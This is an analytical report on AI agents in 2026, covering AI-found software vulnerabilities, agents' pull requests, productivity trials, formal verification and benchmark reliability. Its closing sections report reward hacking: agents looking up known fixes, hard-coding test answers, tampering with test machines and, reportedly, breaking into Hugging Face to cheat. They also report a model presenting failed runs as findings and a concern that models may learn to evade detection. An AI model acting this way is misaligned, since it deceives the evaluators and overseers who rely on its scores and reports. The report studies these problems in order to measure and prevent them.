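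Since 26 October, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities only in public, ending coordinated disclosure for them, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Public reporting saves the maintainers the work of handling these vulnerabilities in secret and lets anyone help, but it also lets attackers read the reports.

Anthropic reported some flaws more than once, which added to the work of handling reports. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company's total of reported flaws fell between October and November because many turned out to be duplicates of its other findings.

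Sending fewer reports would give maintainers some relief, and some of them had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down. But others may find a flaw while its first finder waits to report it. Google and Anthropic found the same server-firmware flaw within four months of each other, and Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them. Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

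### How many flaws maintainers fixed

Anthropic's ledger is a public list with one entry for each finding that the company has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, reviewed the ledger in November and counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more marked reported, so about 4% were marked fixed. Anthropic's dashboard for the same day shows 629 fixes, or 12%.

KIberblick, a German site that compared the dashboard with the ledger, points out that the dashboard counts every flaw that maintainers have released a fix for, whether or not they answered the report. The ledger's "fixed" label evidently misses many of these. This affects VulnCheck's most striking claim, that Anthropic's findings grew by nearly 12,000 in two months while fixes grew by only 15. Garrity had recorded 421 fixes on the dashboard in early September, so by the dashboard's count maintainers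 fixed about 200 more flaws in the same period.

The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600. Anthropic's glossary uses the label only when two of its own entries turn out to describe the same bug, so the rise shows poor bookkeeping and probably some wasted effort for maintainers. VulnCheck also seems to misread this rise, treating it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them.

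The better figure is still low. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed an earlier count of 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes, or 6%. The share has since doubled, and it will probably keep rising because many of the reports are recent. But even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by May, about 970 of those early reports, or 61%, would still have had no fix more than five months later. The true number could be lower if many of those reports were duplicates, and higher if some fixes were for later reports.

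Vulnerabilities are fixed faster where paid staff are responsible for the code. In its May update, Anthropic said that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, had over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic also says that more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems have been fixed, though many of these may have been far simpler than a memory error in someone else's program.

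Careful checking before a report probably also helps. KIberblick runs a small AI-assisted search and sends maintainers a reproducible demonstration with each report. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% of them now have a fix. Those projects may have been easier to deal with, and they received an average of eight reports each, far fewer than some maintainers receive.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

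OpenAI tried to do more of the work before involving the maintainers. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which it published on 4 November 2026, describes an automated process for finding flaws in the Linux kernel, showing that an attacker could use them, and writing repairs. One run validated 948 flaws that would let somebody with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's list prices for its models.

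According to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), agents first picked the 2.8 million lines that seemed most likely to contain flaws, about 7% of the kernel, and searched them for possible flaws. To rule out false alarms, agents had to demonstrate each flaw on an isolated virtual machine. They then developed the demonstrations into complete attacks on standard Linux systems with the usual protections switched on, and wrote patches. A person checked every attack and patch.

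There is little reason to doubt that nearly all of the 948 flaws are real, because a working attack is about the strongest confirmation a flaw can have. It is less clear how many were new. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. If that share applies to the 948, about 630 were new.

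The much-quoted cost of $1,279 per flaw also depends on the stage at which flaws are counted. The process found 1,724 flaws in all, including many that didn't give full control, at an average cost of about $700. OpenAI also tried its attacks in the hardened environment of a Google hacking contest, where 21 of them gained full control. Dividing the same total cost by 21 gives about $58,000 each. OpenNET compares the $1,279 with prizes of $20,000 to $70,000 for a single attack of this kind at hacking contests. That comparison makes the saving look larger than it is, because a prize has to pay for a person's time, while OpenAI's figure leaves out the staff who built the process and checked its results.

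OpenAI writes that the process generated patches and that the kernel's maintainers are moving quickly, but a patch protects nobody until the maintainers accept and release it. OpenAI's figure of 948 is a count of validated flaws, not fixes, although Fadilpašić's headline credits the model with both finding and patching them.

The maintainers were already under heavy strain when OpenAI published. TechSpot (2026) reports that in September the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman showed that the number of recorded vulnerabilities fixed per release had climbed to nearly 2,000, after staying around 500 for several years. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". OpenAI's one run found almost as many flaws as two releases used to fix. Flaws that come with patches people have already checked should be quicker to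 deal with than bare reports, but somebody still has to decide whether each patch is right. Automatic checks can't settle that, as the AI Cyber Challenge repairs showed.

### PHP and the race to install a fix

Releasing a fix can temporarily increase the danger, because anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Techzine reports that earlier in 2026, Linux kernel developers quietly fixed a flaw called Dirty Frag, but a third party worked out what the change was for, and the discoverer had to publish in a hurry. Because of this risk, Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing a flaw's full technical details. PHP's maintainers and their partners had much less time than 30 days.

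On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that nearly 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that had existed for decades. The flaws could let an attacker take over a web server without a password, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). Researchers at the security company Wiz ranked the flaws among the most severe ever found in PHP, "and arguably in software history".

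People and models found the PHP flaws together. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security company Calif identified one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz found both independently. Calif was in an OpenAI programme that pairs models with human experts, who review findings before maintainers see them. The Next Web reported that the audits behind the discoveries had used both OpenAI and Google models. Sabin credits the model with only part of the discovery, so the PHP flaws are weaker evidence of what an agent can do alone than the OpenBSD flaw is.

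OpenAI says it spent two months leading a coalition to prepare for the release. PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes, while Wiz, Cloudflare and others got protections ready to give sites some defence before the details came out. But Booth (2026), in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*, reports that details leaked online and that attempts to exploit the flaws surged while researchers were still rushing to patch them.

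Governments, including those of the United States and Japan, told companies to install the fixes or consider taking their sites offline. Certain Wikipedia services and the forum 4chan went offline until their operators had patched them. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK.

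It is hard to know how much credit the response deserves. Wiz's researchers said that showing the flaws were exploitable had taken "an exceptionally complex chain of steps", and that difficulty may have held attackers back even on unpatched servers. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed, because five days is a short time and careful intruders try to avoid detection. The decoys do show that attackers had a working method within days, so any site that installed the fix on its ordinary maintenance schedule was taking a real risk.

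### Vulnerabilities and attacks in 2026

VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs (entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities) published in 2026 up to 9 November. According to the French technology site Clubic, the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI.

The share of these flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but the total has doubled, so the number exploited has roughly doubled too, to some 1,400 in 2026 so far. A company that patches only exploited flaws would therefore have about twice as much work as a year ago.

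VulnCheck traced 442 of the year's CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published, and found that attackers had exploited two of them. It takes this as a sign that flaws found by Anthropic are of little use to attackers. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, about six of the 442 would be exploited, but chance alone would produce two or fewer about 5% of the time, so the difference is suggestive at best. Even if the difference is real, Anthropic's disclosure process could also explain it. Anthropic reports flaws privately and withholds the details until users have had time to install a fix. If this works, attackers should exploit fewer of the flaws, however dangerous they were when the model found them.

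## Agents' code changes in working projects

The maintainers who receive vulnerability reports from AI systems also receive code from them. Much of it arrives as pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for developing open-source software. These are public, so researchers can count how many the maintainers merge. Unlike benchmarks, the counts describe ordinary use, but researchers don't control which tasks the agents get.

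### Pull requests on GitHub

Most of this research relies on the AIDev dataset. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests from five coding agents, and *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that it later grew to 932,791. AIDev's creators identify an agent's work by marks such as the account that opened the pull request or a label that the agent's platform adds. If a developer submits an agent's code without such a mark, the code doesn't appear in the dataset.

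Many studies use a subset of AIDev containing 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 projects that at least 100 GitHub users have starred (bookmarked). OpenAI's Codex opened 65% of these pull requests, and Claude Code opened only 459. They date from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), so the agents that opened them are much older than the frontier models of late 2026.

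*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 pull requests that had received a final decision, all from projects with at least 500 stars. Maintainers had merged 6,774 of them, or 61%.

Acceptance rates vary widely around that average, depending on the agent and the kind of change. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), maintainers accepted 83% of the pull requests from Codex and 45% of those from GitHub's Copilot agent. They accepted documentation and changes to build settings more often than new features and bug fixes. Codex's acceptance rate for documentation was 92%. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis in which maintainers merged larger changes less often, which fits the early results on SWE-bench Pro, where success fell as the number of files rose. The differences between kinds of task may shrink as a project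 matures, since *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found more uniform merge rates in the last of the four stages it compared.

Comparisons between agents' and humans' pull requests have to account for who submitted them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) points out that even before coding agents existed, an author's standing helped to explain whether a project merged their code. One study of Claude Code accounted for this by comparing pull requests from the same authors in the same projects. Maintainers merged the pull requests these authors created with Claude Code less often than the ones they wrote themselves, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change*.

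### What a merge rate leaves out

Developers choose which tasks to give an agent. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests from 157 projects and found that developers tended to use Claude Code for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), documentation and tests. A high merge rate on such work is weak evidence of how well the agent would handle a difficult bug.

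People may also rewrite the code before merging it. Watanabe and colleagues report that 45% of the merged pull requests needed further changes, often to fix bugs or follow the project's standards. These pull requests still count as full successes in the agent's merge rate.

Coding products also differ in when they open a pull request. Copilot opens one automatically after a maintainer assigns it an issue. With Codex in 2025, a developer could inspect the finished code first and open a pull request only if it looked good. Suppose two agents each write acceptable code in 60 of 100 attempts. If every attempt by the first agent becomes a pull request, maintainers merge 60%. If developers discard 27 of the second agent's 40 bad attempts before opening pull requests, maintainers merge 60 of 73, or 82%, although the second agent is no better. This difference could explain some of the gap in merge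 rates between Codex and Copilot.

Even a single agent's rate depends on which pull requests a study counts. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives Copilot a rate of 68%, compared with 45% in the task-level study. The 68% covers only closed pull requests on which somebody other than the creator had commented, in projects with certain licences, which probably explains most of the difference. The paper also warns against ranking the agents, because its data cover 32 weeks of Devin's activity but only 13 of Cursor's.

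A merge doesn't prove that anyone looked closely at the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of a human review. In the sample from projects with at least 500 stars, only 11% lacked any human comment. People may look more closely at code in popular projects, or they may often comment without filing a formal review. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which a merge was a poor guide to the code's later quality.

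Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Maintainers may close a pull request because somebody else has already solved the problem or because they have lost interest. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites work in which only 35.7% of rejected pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. If that share held for the 11,048 pull requests above, of which maintainers rejected 39%, about 14% of the total would be clear failures. But a separate study of 717 closed pull requests found no visible reason for a third of the rejections, so some failures may have gone unrecorded.

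What happens to the code later is a better sign of quality, but the evidence so far is mixed. One analysis found that developers modify agents' code less often than human code, but that when they do, they are more often correcting a mistake.

### Trials with developers

Merge rates can't show whether an agent saved time, because nobody knows how long the developer would have needed without it. METR addressed this in 2025 with a randomised trial. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

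The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. The slowdown itself is out of date, since it was measured with models from early 2025 and developers who knew their projects unusually well. Their misjudgment still matters because much of the later evidence relies on people's reports about their own work.

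METR repeated the experiment with newer models. According to its *Progress Report* (February 2026), the new data suggest that recent models do speed developers up considerably, but METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable.

Some developers who had come to depend on AI declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six. AI would then save four of the 20 hours, or 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks where AI helps, the measured saving falls to one hour out of 14, or 7%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the one in the raw data.

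The other problem was that many developers now run several agents at once. A developer might take 90 minutes on a task that used to take 60, but finish two others in that time. Timing each task would show a 50% slowdown, although the developer's output has doubled.

A survey avoids both problems but depends on people's judgment. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants' median estimate was that AI tools made them work three times as fast. Their median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected such a gap. For example, a person who can write small tools in minutes with AI may write many that would not have been worth an afternoon's work.

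The participants estimated the change in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, during METR's first trial. They and the trial's developers weren't the same people doing the same work, so both results could be right. But the developers also thought that AI was helping them, and their measured times showed that it wasn't. METR itself gives tentative reasons to doubt that the gains are as large as people say.

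The amount of code merged is also inconclusive evidence of how much agents raise productivity. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several economic models to infer from this that coding agents had more than doubled how much a researcher at Anthropic gets done. The inference assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, but agents may well write longer code for the same job. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

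### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR later studied Anthropic much more closely. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw internal data on training methods, computing power and unreleased models. According to a passage from METR's report in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they also saw Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work and its forecasts for a future model.

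METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Growth in AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
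| The same growth under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look larger, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz notes that, based on public models alone, someone could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. Anthropic's internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

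METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's speed, the company would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, but it thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025.

The estimate could therefore be right even if people still do the most important work. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training entirely by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on the benchmarks behind AECI, and METR is unsure how closely progress on those benchmarks tracks progress in less clearly defined work.

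Outsiders can check only part of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow development down. The public evidence comes mainly from benchmarks, and on its own it is consistent with almost any answer from hardly faster to nearly three times as fast. The redacted evidence may have narrowed that range, but METR says much of it was open to several interpretations.

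How much weight to give the figure of two depends largely on how far one trusts METR. It took no payment, and it disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. But it needs companies' permission for such access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a good deal at stake. Still, METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to reveal that there were important redactions, which makes the assessment considerably more useful than a company's own announcement.

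### Epoch's test on its own work

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. Epoch AI tested a wider range of work. It gave models tasks that its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong's November test included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee either.

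A model that scores 65% can't necessarily take over 65% of the work. Epoch would have rejected every one of these results or sent it back for revision, so a person still has to find and correct the mistakes. Models may also have met the easier requirements and missed those that would take up most of a person's time.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A quick look at the failed runs would probably have revealed the cause. This is more serious than a coding mistake, because the experiment ran to the end and produced a result that looked meaningful. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a graph too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch designer made a simple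 one.

The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the tasks were clearly defined. They became so good at one basic charting task that Epoch removed it from the test. Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult, but the average score can then stay low while models take over more of the actual work.

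The standard is high, since even good employees often have to revise a first draft. It is also Epoch's own, and another organisation might accept work that Epoch would send back. Still, unlike most coding benchmarks, the test measures whether the people who would otherwise do the work are willing to use the result.

### Changes that a program can check

In some projects, a program can check whether a very large piece of an agent's work is right, so nobody has to read all of it. The clearest example is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, in a form that a program called a proof checker can verify step by step. People have seldom done this because it takes so much work. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took about 20 person-years.

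Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) notes that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, the Google service that also supplied the flaws in CyberGym.

The project began with existing fuzzing tests, which are programs that pass arbitrary input to some of a library's functions. Because fuzzing can never try every possible input, software converted each test into a mathematical statement that the compiled program won't fail on any input of up to 64 MB, and Claude had to prove it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a typical proof is 600,000 lines long for a program of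 18,000 machine instructions. At that size, the total of 180 million lines would cover about 300 tests.

If a program has a bug that can make it fail, the statement is false and has no valid proof. Trying to prove the statement exposes bugs that fuzzing has missed. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of these bugs, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files.

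Proofs suit agents because checking one is far easier than writing one. A person who read 1,000 lines an hour would need 15 working weeks to read a proof of 600,000 lines, but nobody has to read it, because the checker accepts or rejects it. The agent can make as many attempts as its budget allows. In most long tasks, an unnoticed mistake can spoil the steps that follow, but the checker rejects any proof that depends on a wrong step. The proof can also be clumsy or far too long. Those flaws would matter a great deal in an ordinary pull request, and poor code was one reason maintainers rejected benchmark solutions that had passed the hidden tests.

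People still have to check what each proof covers. *Pre-QED* (2026), which describes what appears to be the same project under the name OSS-Verify, explains that a proof covers only the calls that the test program makes, so an application that uses the library in another way gets no guarantee. The work is also limited to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V chips, while most phones and personal computers use other kinds. *Pre-QED* questions whether tests written for fuzzing are a good basis for proofs, since they were not designed to define correct behaviour. Some do check for more than crashes, for instance that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original.

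A smaller project shows that verified code still carries risk from the assumptions behind its proof. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The core of xv6 has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million, or 240 for every line of code. The proof shows, for example, that the core won't crash, but not that every program will keep making progress or that one program can't read another's data. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal description of the RISC-V chip, which such proofs use to define what each instruction does. If that description is wrong, even a valid proof may not apply to the real machine.

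Hobbyists use agents in a similar way to rebuild the source code of commercial video games. Players receive only machine code, which people can hardly read. To recover the source code, a hobbyist writes code for one function at a time, compiles it with the compiler that the game's developers used, and compares the output with the original. The function is done when the two match exactly. Volunteer teams have often needed years to rebuild a game this way.

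The job suits agents because they can automatically compare each attempt with the original. This gives them even more guidance than MirrorCode does, because the comparison covers the program's instructions as well as its output. It also lets them finish one small part before starting the next.

Code can match the original exactly and still be hard to understand. Compiling a game usually removes the programmers' comments and most of the names they chose, so an agent has to invent new ones. The code can still match if all the new names are misleading, and a person will notice the problem only when they try to read or change it.

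## How test results and announcements can mislead

Few checks on an agent's work are as strict as a proof checker or an exact comparison with a game's machine code. With a weaker check, an agent can get a good score without doing the work, or do the work and still fail. The people who run a test also affect the result by choosing the harness, the budget and which runs to report.

### Reward hacking

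Reward hacking, or exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, can be very simple. Suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, but the tests try only three lists. The agent can pass by storing the three sorted lists and returning the right one, without writing any code that sorts.

An agent can also look up the known fix, which is often on the web or in the project's stored history. Some agents did this in SEC-bench Pro. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit that the coding company Cursor published in June 2026. A model reviewed 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without being told which had passed, and classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix. When Cursor removed the projects' histories and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score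 of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell by less than one point.

The 63% overstates how much the lookups added to the score. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in about 400 of the roughly 637 tasks it passed, but without access to the fixes it passed only about 100 fewer, so it could evidently solve most of those 400 without looking up the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. A frontier model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed, and it still passed 237 of them (68%) with GitHub blocked.

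A run in which the model cheated is hard to score because it gives little evidence of whether the model could have succeeded honestly. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and Sol's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

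| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its usual rule may understate what Sol can do, but excluding the runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

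A cheating rate also depends on the test and the instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from open access on SWE-bench Pro, but *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey by Rogero (2026) of the research institute MIRI, reports METR's finding that the model tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode. Cursor saw more cheating attempts when it told models to keep working without stopping. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models reward hack more often. Cursor's newer Claude results suggest that they do, but its GPT results don't show the same rise, and stronger models reward hacked less on another benchmark.

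### How reviewers catch it

Reviewers usually have a model read the logs and then check the suspicious runs themselves. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual inspection to flag runs, and several people decide whether to change a run's score. *SWE-Marathon* used a model to give each of 1,300 runs a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score of around 0.3 marks the first step towards an exploit, such as probing the scoring program, and 0.85 or more means the submitted work deliberately bypasses the check.

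The rules also have to define cheating. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reviewers count an attempt to cheat only if the agent's commands show its purpose. They don't require a written admission, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. Attempts that failed or that the agent later reversed still count. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several detection methods with human review and found model judges highly effective in clear cases. Unclear cases still require judgement, so it helps that *OWE-Bench* reports the eleven borderline attempts it did not count.

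A sudden jump on a single benchmark is another warning sign. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin of Poolside, describes a model the company was training that gained about 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend but didn't improve on other tests. The model could read the project's later history, which contained the fixes.

Removing such shortcuts before the test is better than looking for cheating afterwards. Dan and colleagues let the agent contact only the model during a run, then apply its code changes to a fresh copy of the project and grade them there. The fresh copy matters because some agents that couldn't download a fix had altered other software on the test machine, and those changes didn't show up in their submitted code.

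Many benchmarks have needed repairs of this kind. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, used coding agents to search ten popular agent benchmarks for weaknesses and found 219. On most of the ten, an agent could get a nearly perfect score without solving any tasks, though this doesn't show how often agents had done so. On four of the benchmarks, automated repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

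Fixing a test can't remove every way to cheat, and Rogero reports that agents often look for another way when one is blocked. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test. A model that is never caught may still be cheating. METR writes that it could become more concerned if it saw much less misbehavior in future models, because they might have learned to evade detection.

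### Harness and budget

The harness affects scores in many tests besides the Civilization V games. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Claude models did better with one web-browsing harness, while OpenAI's did better with another. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a general-purpose harness scored lower than a specialised one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On three benchmarks, agents had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. Another harness could have inflated scores, because its built-in examples included actual tasks from the benchmark. The researchers discovered this only when they analysed the logs, and they excluded its results.

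Comparisons of harnesses need repeat runs as a control, because results vary even when the setup stays the same. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and repeated some runs with the same setup. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness was consistently best. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model but led one of them by 14 with another.

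Cost varies more than accuracy between harnesses. For the same model, the most expensive harness in Liu and Han's study cost anywhere from under 10% more than the cheapest to three or four times as much. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, while success rates differed by at most eight percentage points.

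These small differences in accuracy come from well-developed harnesses with plenty of context for the task. The harness matters much more when the context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model a window of only 20,480 tokens and compared two versions of a harness. The version that shortened old tool results and reacted when the agent got stuck solved 72 of 169 tasks, while the other solved 43. A poor fit between model and harness can also lower scores. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT models scored higher in OpenAI's own Codex harness than in one that offered only a command line, by 25% for GPT-5 but only 4% for GPT-5.4.

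Adding tasks to a benchmark doesn't solve this problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how far a ranking would stay the same under new conditions, where 1 means perfectly reliable. For models tested in several harnesses on one benchmark, their formula is

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *H*/*h* + *R*/(*t* × *h*))

*M* is how much the models differ overall. *T* is how much their relative performance changes from task to task, and *H* is how much it changes from harness to harness. *R* is the remaining variation, and *t* and *h* are the numbers of tasks and harnesses. With unlimited tasks, the terms with *t* disappear, but *H*/*h* stays. If *H* equals *M* and there are two harnesses, reliability can't exceed 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 0.67. Four harnesses would raise the limit to 0.80.

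Hardy and colleagues found that 22 benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and harness with reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. Reliability for ranking the models themselves was 0.15 to 0.84, and unlimited extra tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.1. A leaderboard that helps buyers choose a product can therefore still be a poor guide to which model is better.

The token limit matters at least as much. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. In security tests, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. It can also hide progress, because newer models gained more from the extra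 tokens.

Those gains take more and more tokens to achieve. In an earlier analysis of security tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, going from 25 to 50 million tokens adds five, and adding five more takes another 50 million. More computing also doesn't help on every task. AISI saw scores level off early on a healthcare test, and thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a higher reasoning setting failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, although the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

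AISI's remedy is to report a curve of scores at several budgets. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, a single score is a lower limit on what the model can do. Liu and Han's remedy is to publish a rerun beside every comparison of harnesses.

### Faulty tests

Benchmark builders can make mistakes that no choice of harness will fix. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch them. Its users check whether an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and whether a passing result means that the agent completed the task.

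Researchers applied a checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in how they judged success, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The errors made some scores too high and others too low.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | Some requests are impossible, so an agent that does nothing passes | 38 points too high |
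| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Tests vary too few features of the input | about 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on web software | Checks accept signs of an attack that didn't work | about 33 points too high |
| OSWorld, web-browser tasks | Websites have changed since the tasks were written | 28 points too low |

An agent that did nothing on τ-bench scored higher than an agent running on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Testing a useless agent is a simple way to find errors in a benchmark, and few results are as easy to interpret.

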